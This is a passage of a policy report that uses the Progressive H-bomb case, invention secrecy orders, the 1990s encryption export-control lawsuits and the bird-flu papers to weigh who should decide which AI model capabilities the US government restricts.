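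Officials have rarely used this power. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing since 1992 (Department of Energy, *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*, 2001). The owners did not contest the decision, so no court reviewed it. Secrecy News later reported that an official recalled at least one other case, also involving laser enrichment.

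People with access to Restricted Data can challenge its classification, but their appeals stay within the Department of Energy. The interagency panel that has released many old documents has no role in them.

### The case against *The Progressive*

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and the magazine maintained that any diligent researcher could find the same information. An editor sent the article to the department to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

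The government had to sue because anyone could still print the information despite its secret status. Judge Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, temporarily barred publication the next day and heard full argument on 26 March. Anthropic, by contrast, had no hearing before Lutnick's letter took effect.

Government lawyers conceded that some of the material was public but argued that the danger came from putting certain concepts together for the first time (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Their main expert was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical physicists on the wartime bomb project. He swore that the manuscript described the essential design of a thermonuclear weapon and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew that design. The magazine filed its own affidavits, including one by Theodore Postol that drew on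 an article Bethe had published.

Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided that it would only add more opinions. He read the affidavits himself and concluded that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and not public. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on dead ends. He pointed out that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and that nobody noticed the oversight for about a year.

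The main legal obstacle to blocking the article was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that a court could block publication only if disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren thought the cases differed because the Vietnam study was history, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and no specific statute was involved. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

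The judge offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, led by a lawyer or retired judge. They did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

The injunction bound only the magazine and the people connected with it. In September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed a letter containing similar information. The government abandoned its case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

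The letter supports the magazine's claim that outsiders could work out the design. It would be better evidence if it predated the lawsuit, which publicly revealed that an amateur could describe the design correctly.

### Comparing the cost of two mistakes

Warren wrote that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite opinions on the issues before him. Since he could not be sure who was right, he also compared the harm each possible mistake could do. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, though someone could later correct the error, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

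He used no numbers, but his argument can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that publication causes the harm. Let *S* be the cost of suppressing a harmless article and *H* the cost of publishing a harmful one, and assume that a correct decision costs nothing:

expected cost of suppressing = (1 − *p*) × *S*

expected cost of publishing = *p* × *H*

Suppressing the article is the cheaper choice when *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *H*). If the harm is 100 times as bad as a wrongful suppression, that threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. With *S* set at 1 and *H* at 100, the comparison looks like this:

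| Probability of harm | Expected cost of suppressing | Expected cost of publishing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.1 | publish |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.5 | publish |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 | suppress, barely |
| 5% | 0.95 | 5 | suppress |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50 | suppress |

The answer depends as much on *H* as on *p*. If the harm is only ten times as bad as wrongful suppression, the threshold rises to 9%, and if it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A judge who believes the harm would be the end of civilisation will therefore suppress almost anything, which gives government lawyers a strong reason to describe it that way.

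The probability and the harm also have to describe the same event. Warren had evidence that the article might speed up some country's weapons programme, but the harm he weighed was nuclear annihilation. Suppose the article had a 20% chance of speeding up a programme, and the faster programme had a 1% chance of leading to a war that would not otherwise have happened. The probability of the catastrophe is then 0.2%, which favours publication if *H* is 100 and suppression if it is 1,000. Nobody could have given Warren reliable figures for either probability.

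Suppression also helps only if it keeps the information secret. If there was a 90% chance that a foreign government would get the same information elsewhere, the injunction prevented only a tenth of the expected harm. With *H* at 100, the threshold then rises from 1% to about 9%. Warren answered that delay can be valuable in itself, citing Hitler's failure to get his V-1 and V-2 weapons working in time to affect the war. The injunction delayed publication by about six months.

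Justice Stewart's test is far stricter than this arithmetic. A 5% chance of harm is enough to justify suppression in the table, but a harm that unlikely would not "surely" happen. Warren's formal findings state that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage, although most of his opinion describes what it "could" do. The stricter test makes sense if judges distrust the government's estimates, or if they worry that letting the government suppress one article will lead it to suppress many others.

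The same comparison can be applied to an AI model, but with different values. A 30-day delay does much less damage than a permanent ban. If the damage from the delay is 1, the damage from the ban is 50 and the harm they are meant to prevent is 100, a 1% risk of that harm is enough to justify the delay, while the ban requires a 33% risk. Restricting a model can also harm security. The security leaders who objected to the withdrawal of Fable 5 said that defenders were losing a tool, so *S* would have to include the attacks that defenders failed to stop without it.

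### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act covers inventions described in patent applications. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). The office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely.

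At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, the highest total in the five years covered by the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave an unofficial total of 6,543 for fiscal year 2025.

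Most orders apply to inventions that the government helped to develop. The patent office calls an order on a purely private inventor a "John Doe" order, and it issued 76 of these in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about one in nine of all new orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought John Doe orders might be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge but knew of none.

An inventor can petition the Commissioner for Patents to lift a secrecy order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Neither official is independent of the government, and the Commissioner must rely on the agency that requested secrecy to judge whether the danger remains.

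The Act does, however, let inventors claim compensation. Once the patent office finds that an invention would otherwise qualify for a patent, the inventor can ask the agency that requested the order to pay for the damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. A court can therefore award compensation without deciding whether the secrecy was justified. Anthropic had no comparable claim under the export-control statute for the 18 days when it could not sell Fable 5.

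### Whether these statutes reach AI models

An AI developer can easily avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by keeping its weights and training methods as trade secrets instead of filing for patents. A secrecy order could still cover a patent application for a new training method, or for a weapon designed with a model's help.

The Atomic Energy Act could also apply to AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. They suggest that an open model's weights might be born secret if users could extract such information from them. The restriction might apply only to the outputs of a closed model, because its developer can filter what users see. They note that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena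 a developer to examine a model's outputs.

Zhang and Henderson rate the chance of liability for such outputs as high, which seems too confident. They rely heavily on Judge Warren's opinion, which no appeals court reviewed. *The Progressive* also had a finished text in front of it and an explicit warning from the Department of Energy, whereas a developer usually doesn't know what its model will tell a particular user. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren inferred the editors' "reason to believe" largely from the danger of the information, and that developers have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models. If a court accepted that argument, a company would increase its legal exposure by publishing an honest risk assessment.

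The department's rule is a further obstacle because the Secretary would have to identify the restricted information in writing, which is straightforward for a passage in a manuscript but much harder for billions of numerical weights. Before deciding whether the First Amendment protects the release of weights, a court would also have to consider whether they count as speech, a question that first arose over encryption software.

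The Energy Department has made no known public statement applying the Restricted Data category to an AI model. It has worked with developers instead. In October 2024 President Biden told it to develop classified tests of whether AI models could increase nuclear risks. By then its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for about six months. Anthropic believed this was the first use of an advanced commercial model in a top-secret environment (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)).

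The collaboration then produced a classifier that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that NNSA had written at a level it could share with the company. Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts because it could not show the agency its customers' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of them. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, and a second system recognised them as harmless.

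Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training. Morland had not been given access to classified documents either, yet Bethe thought his article revealed the design. A sufficiently capable model might do the same. Her argument is stronger for the models tested so far. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, the three American weapons laboratories are building their own model on classified data partly because commercial models often answer their questions poorly. But a model of little use to a weapons designer might still help a beginner.

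Even on the broadest reading, the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. A model that finds flaws in software or helps someone make a pathogen falls outside it, and Congress has created no similar category for either field. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists told Judge Warren that genetic engineering might one day lead to discoveries too destructive to publish, and urged the government and the magazine to settle out of court.

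## Encryption software under export control, 1992–2000

The United States has restricted software as a weapon before. Until the end of 1996 the State Department kept strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, on the Munitions List with tanks and body armour. Anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence. By then banks, telephone companies and ordinary computer users needed encryption too, and critics complained that the controls made the people they were meant to protect less secure.

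### Why encryption counted as a weapon

The NSA intercepts foreign communications but learns much less from messages it cannot decipher. Its deputy director, William Crowell, said in a 1995 sworn statement that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide vital information from the government.

The State and Commerce departments ran the export system, but the NSA strongly influenced which department's list a product went on and whether a product on the Munitions List could get a licence. The choice of list mattered because Commerce's rules were looser. The NSA was advising on products whose spread would make its own work harder.

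Officials expressed the limit as a key length. A key is a string of bits, and a cipher with an *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible keys. An attacker with no cleverer method has to try them one by one, so each extra bit doubles the work:

- 40 bits: 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2^56, or about 72,000 trillion keys, which is 65,536 times as many

Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* describes a 1992 agreement, negotiated with a software trade association, in which the State Department eased export rules for two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Most stronger products stayed on the Munitions List, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress requested from the council, a private body that advises the government. The restricted products included most that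 used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government had published in the 1970s and that protected much of the world's financial system.

Key length is even easier to establish than training compute, because anyone can read it off a product's design. But key length could understate a product's strength. A product could encrypt a message several times with a permitted cipher, as triple-DES does, and end up much stronger than the limit allowed. The National Research Council wanted exporters to design their products so that users could not encrypt repeatedly.

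Export controls also led many companies to weaken the encryption in their domestic products, because they preferred to sell one version everywhere.

### *Karn*: the book and the diskette

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. The book includes source code (human-readable program text) for several ciphers. The department said he did not need one. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code. The department classified the diskette as a "defense article" and rejected two appeals, the second in June 1995.

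Karn sued, arguing that it was arbitrary to treat the book and the diskette differently. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey refused to consider that claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the arms-export statute bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles. Karn replied that Congress had only protected the writing of the list, so that a court could still decide whether a particular diskette was on it. Richey found this reading "strained and unreasonable" and worried that every disappointed exporter would sue. The list used broad phrases such as software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy", so his ruling left the department free to decide what they covered. (Today's export-control statute also excludes this kind of review, though with different wording.)

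The bar on judicial review did not block constitutional claims. Richey assumed, without deciding, that Karn's code and its comments were speech. Which test applied then depended on why the government was restricting them. A rule aimed at the ideas in a text is presumptively invalid, but a rule with another purpose has to meet only the easier test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards. Under that test, the government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Richey accepted that officials restricted machine-readable code because it helped foreigners encrypt their messages, so he applied the easier test and ruled for the government.

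Karn objected on factual grounds that the diskette could not encrypt anything until someone added instructions and compiled the code (translated it into a form a computer can run), and that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy judgment and wrote that he would not look into it even if it were a question of fact. He made no finding on whether the diskette worked as an encryption device. The only difference he identified between the diskette and the book was that the code in the book took more time and effort to use, which Karn conceded.

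That difference is real, and Judge Warren relied on a similar one in 1979, when he thought the bomb article could save a foreign government time. But Warren read competing affidavits on how much the article would reveal. Richey didn't ask how much time the diskette would save, or whether anyone the NSA was watching would need it.

### *Bernstein*: a licence to publish

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions that restated the code almost line by line. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued, the department dropped the restriction on the paper but kept it on the code and the instructions. Because it was also controlling English prose, the government had trouble arguing that it was concerned only with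 what software does.

Bernstein's program Snuffle was partly a political argument. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fixed-length value and are used to check for errors and sign documents. He showed how to build encryption around a hash function. He left the hash function out of the code he submitted, so that code could not encrypt anything on its own.

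A federal trial judge in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher relied on sworn statements from cryptographers that they use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code can also control a computer, but Fletcher replied that source code cannot run until somebody compiles it. She also thought that if "one drop of direct functionality" removed constitutional protection, the government could restrict speech once computers responded to spoken commands.

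The panel objected to the licensing procedure but did not decide whether the government could ever restrict such code. It applied the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor must decide within a short fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The encryption rules met none of these conditions. Officials asked only whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. The regulations also ruled out judicial review.

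Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code to encrypt things and only a few want to discuss it. He thought the rules were aimed at a tool, because they covered hardware as well as software but not printed articles. In his view, Bernstein could still argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

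Fletcher's opinion was law for less than five months. On 30 September 1999 a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case, and the court withdrew the opinion. The full court never ruled on whether the licensing rules were constitutional.

### *Junger*: protected, but not immune

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his class. In July 1997 officials told him that four of his five programs were controlled. They also said he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code.

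The trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that what encryption code does outweighs what it expresses. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. A court should consider the code's function later, when it weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. The government must then show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would actually reduce them.

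Martin accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange of code, but found that the record did not settle whether it did. Richey had refused to consider that question. Commerce had just changed its rules, so the appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones.

| | Is source code speech? | How the court treated what the code does | What happened |
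|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* | Assumed, not decided | As the government's reason for the rule, which the court would not question | Government won; an appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed |
| *Bernstein* | Yes, as cryptographers use it | As no reason to remove protection | Licensing scheme struck down; opinion withdrawn |
| *Junger* | Yes | As part of the government's interest, which it must prove | Sent back to be judged under new rules |

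### Weights, outputs and access

An AI developer that wanted to use these cases would have to fit them to something other than source code.

Model weights are the hardest to fit into the encryption precedents. Nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea, and no person wrote them, so they look more like object code than source code. The Ninth Circuit panel relied on evidence that cryptographers communicate in source code. The nearest equivalent for weights is that researchers publish them so that others can study how a model works or check its results. That argument is reasonable for a laboratory that releases its weights, but weak for a company that keeps them secret and sells access. In either case, the developer's research papers and training code have a much better claim to First Amendment protection than the weights.

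A model's outputs look more like ordinary speech, because they are mostly sentences or source code. If officials restricted answers because of the information they contain, they would be regulating content, which Richey said the encryption rules did not do. A program that exploits a software flaw is closer to Junger's case, and the government could base a restriction on what the program does. None of the three courts had to decide whose speech machine-written text is. The developer might claim an editor's interest in what its model produces, and the user might claim an interest in receiving the answer.

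Access to a running model is closest to Nelson's idea of a tool, at least for a customer who uses it to repair software or process invoices. But his argument that the encryption rules were general would not help Commerce defend Lutnick's June 2026 letter, which named one company and two models. The panel's complaints about procedure would also apply to that letter. Anthropic could have added the panel's point that a speaker's rights are at stake even if the government cuts off only a foreign audience. These arguments all depend on first persuading a judge that selling access to a model is expression. Fletcher expressly limited *Bernstein*, the ruling that went furthest in the plaintiff's favour, on this point by writing that much software is surely not expressive.

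### The 1996 study and the secret evidence

Officials defending the controls could always say that the real reasons were classified. The National Research Council quotes a 1982 article in which Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, argued that public review was not feasible because the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself. In 1993 Congress asked for an independent study and told the defence agencies, including the NSA, to cooperate.

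The committee's 16 members included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA; Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who had long criticised the agency's influence over DES; and Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general whose law firm represented Karn. Thirteen members had full security clearances and received classified briefings. They concluded that the debate over national cryptography policy could be carried on reasonably "on an unclassified basis". The committee published its whole report, with no classified annex.

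This directly answered the claim that critics would agree with the government if they knew what it knew. The members acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether an agency had kept something from them, but thought it unlikely. Several had worked with these agencies before and heard nothing that contradicted their experience, and the agencies had every reason to present their best evidence.

The cleared members concluded only that secret details do not matter to the general shape of policy. They said the details do matter to officials who must "decide tomorrow what to do in a specific case". Applied to the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409, this distinction supports De Mooy's argument for publishing the standard for a designation, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to see the evidence about its own model. The process was also slow. The committee took 18 months from its first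 meeting, and the last clearance came about five months in.

The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. It said products using 56-bit DES should be easy to export, as long as vendors gave the government their technical specifications in confidence. A single workstation had recently found a 40-bit key in about a week. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so trying them all at that speed would take about 1,260 years. The committee thought only very well-funded organisations could sustain a search for a DES key, so DES was likely to be good enough for most purposes for another decade.

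That forecast held for about two years, and outsiders could disprove it because DES was public. In 1997 volunteers pooling their computers over the internet found a DES key after several months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that was also backing Bernstein's suit, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000. The committee had based its estimate on ordinary computers and on who would pay for better ones, and a non-profit was willing to pay.

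### How the controls ended

President Clinton ordered the transfer of most non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list on 15 November 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) put the change into effect at the end of December with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Most of the transferred encryption still needed an export licence. Commerce relaxed the rules mainly for banks and for products with "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key.

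The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the later steps. In 1998 the administration eased controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger ones for customers such as insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. It also retreated from key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users outside countries it linked to terrorism, after a technical review. The Commerce Department put this into effect in January 2000 with a rule that also let people post publicly available source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Some controls remain, but key length alone no longer keeps an ordinary product from being sold abroad.

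### How much the courts caused

The dates are consistent with the lawsuits having had some influence on export policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997), the judge in Bernstein's case ruled that source code was speech several months before Clinton's 1996 order, and struck down the State Department's rules shortly after it. The 1999 announcement came four months after the Ninth Circuit panel's decision. The exception for public source code is the best evidence of influence, because it gave Bernstein and Junger most of what they wanted and did little for companies selling finished products.

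No court had ordered the rest of the change, which freed commercial products of any key length, and the government had won *Karn*. Software companies were losing patience with the controls, foreign competitors could sell strong encryption, and by the late 1990s a majority of House members had sponsored a bill to relax the rules. The 1998 demonstration also made a 56-bit limit hard to defend. Commercial and congressional pressure probably accounts for most of the change, while the lawsuits shaped the treatment of source code and may have hastened the rest.

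The government also changed its rules while each case was on appeal. It had other reasons to change them and may not have been trying to avoid a ruling, but as a result no appeals court left a lasting decision on whether the licensing system was lawful. *Junger*'s holding that source code is protected speech still stands, but it binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

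## Proposals for who should decide which capabilities are restricted

When American officials controlled encryption, the NSA understood the threat better than anyone, but strong encryption would have made its own work harder. Proposals for AI face a similar difficulty, because the people who understand a model or its likely attackers usually have a stake in the decision.

Seven kinds of decision-maker have supporters. A good decision-maker can test a model competently, knows what attackers are doing, gains nothing from the outcome, explains its decisions publicly and finishes before the model is obsolete. None of the seven does well on all five criteria.

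| Decider | Technical skill | Threat information | Conflict of interest | Openness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | High in cyber, less clear in biology | Best | Uses the models it judges | Very low | Weeks |
| Civilian testing body (CAISI) | Good, but limited by staff | From other agencies | Small | High if allowed to publish | Depends on staff |
| Commerce licences | Borrowed from other bodies | From other agencies | Also promotes American exports | Low so far | Hours |
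| Independent assessors | Good but uneven | Little without clearances | Usually paid by the developer | High if free to publish | Weeks or months |
| Expert panel | High in members' own fields | Through briefings | Members may work in the field | Moderate | Months |
| Congress | Low | Through briefings | Lobbying | High | Years |
| Developers | Highest | Mostly from their own users | Severe | The company chooses | Hours or days |

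The entries for bodies that have never done the job are predictions. A law can also have one body write the threshold, another run the tests and a third impose the restriction.

### Amodei's proposal

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to regulate advanced models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release if it concluded from the tests that the risk was unacceptable. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four areas and add "protective measures against political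 favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it published alongside the essay. In one version, an agency reads the developer's risk reports and the outside evaluator's review, and can act only in four situations:

- The developer has not completed the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
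- The assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards working.

The agency could not act on its own view of the risk and might have to sue to get a remedy. It would also have to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards.

These limits would probably have prevented the June order on Fable 5. Amazon's report could not have justified it, because Amazon has a financial stake in Anthropic and would not count as independent.

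The same limits could stop the government from acting on what it knows. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign service has found a way around a model's safeguards. If the evaluator had judged the safeguards adequate, the agency would have no grounds to act until someone reassessed the model, and the evaluator might not have the clearance to read the message. Anthropic offers the limits as options that lawmakers can combine. It also says a government agency could eventually take over the evaluator's job, which would reduce the problem.

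The FAA is an imperfect model for regulating AI. It certifies aircraft against detailed written standards, and nobody has agreed on equivalent standards for AI. It also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, because they know the aircraft best. Congressional investigators criticised that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

### A compulsory review by the NSA

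On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the NSA's voluntary reviews mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and launch plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could launch without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

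Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is hard to rebut, because a tester who cannot read intelligence reports can measure what a model does but has to guess who would misuse it. The bill also covers help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which Trump's order leaves out, but the NSA is not known for expertise in those fields. A compulsory review would also worsen the NSA's conflict of interest by giving it early access to every powerful American model, whether or not the developer wanted to share it.

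### A civilian testing body

A civilian body such as CAISI does not break into foreign networks, so it has less use for the models it would judge. Anthropic's framework says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the whole evaluation itself.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a plan that would require CAISI to test models before release but not let it block them. Developers could launch if CAISI ran out of time. The Institute pointed out that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

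The Institute counts roughly five leading laboratories and thinks that government testing on this scale could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. If each laboratory released a model every two months, CAISI would have 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, two or three would be under way at any time, which looks manageable. Theo Bearman, in the comments collected by Rosen and O'Brien, doubted that government testers alone could keep pace and wanted qualified outsiders to share the work. He is probably right if the rule also covers substantial updates and models that companies use only internally, because there would then be several times as many reviews.

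CAISI is also less independent than it looks. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would put an evaluation programme in the Energy Department instead. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

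### Commerce licences

Lutnick's June letter showed the main advantage of licensing, which is speed, since Anthropic withdrew both models the same evening.

Licensing does badly on most of the other points. BIS relied on CAISI for its technical analysis and published none of the evidence. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, the sort of unequal treatment Amodei's safeguards are meant to prevent. He also warned that a lasting control on model weights would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit foreign researchers. Export licences also do nothing about dangerous users who are American citizens in the United States.

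### Independent assessors and the state auditor laws

Private assessors can publish more than an intelligence agency can, and they have no use of their own for the models. Supporters of using private assessors include Bearman, Amodei and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but none of these laws lets an auditor apply a security label.

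| Law | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor examines | Does the auditor label models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which must hire one every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | No |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The risks of an AI system or model, or controls needed to comply with state law | No |
| California AB 1405 | The client, from a state register | Whatever the client commissions within the law's definition of an audit | No |

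The Illinois law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. An auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Failing to arrange an audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

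An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars a developer from tying its auditor's fee to the result of the audit, and bars each from having a financial interest in the other. It lets the developer require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and restrict the auditor's note-taking.

The developer also chooses the danger thresholds in its own framework, so it could set them too high, follow its own rules, and still get a clean report. To close this gap, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes holding every framework to minimum federal standards, with independent checks on compliance.

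California's SB 813 is closer to the problem of labelling. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Developers don't have to hire one, and the law states that it does not amount to state endorsement of any model. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have one reason to take part, because an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm that a model caused.

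CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules for auditors, including a public register due by January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules.

A Massachusetts bill goes further by requiring developers to hire independent evaluators to assess the models themselves for catastrophic risks every four months. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* that Anthropic broke with other technology companies over the bill.

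The developer would still do the hiring, which risks what Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping". If each of five qualified evaluators independently had a 20% chance of clearing a borderline model, a developer that could sound out all five before hiring one would have about a 67% chance of finding one willing to clear it. If an agency assigned an evaluator at random, the chance would stay at 20%. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases and paying them from a common industry fund.

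### An expert panel: the bird-flu papers

The EU's scientific panel can raise an alert about a model but cannot label one. In the United States, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink addressed a comparable question in biology in 2004. It proposed a board of scientists and security specialists to advise on research that others could misuse. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year.

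The board's hardest case came in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams had separately altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections.

In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had no power to block the papers, but the journals held them while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. The officials never found a workable one. In February 2012 attendees at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full.

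On 30 March the American board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts and hearing further briefings. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier's revision made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Both papers came out by the end of June.

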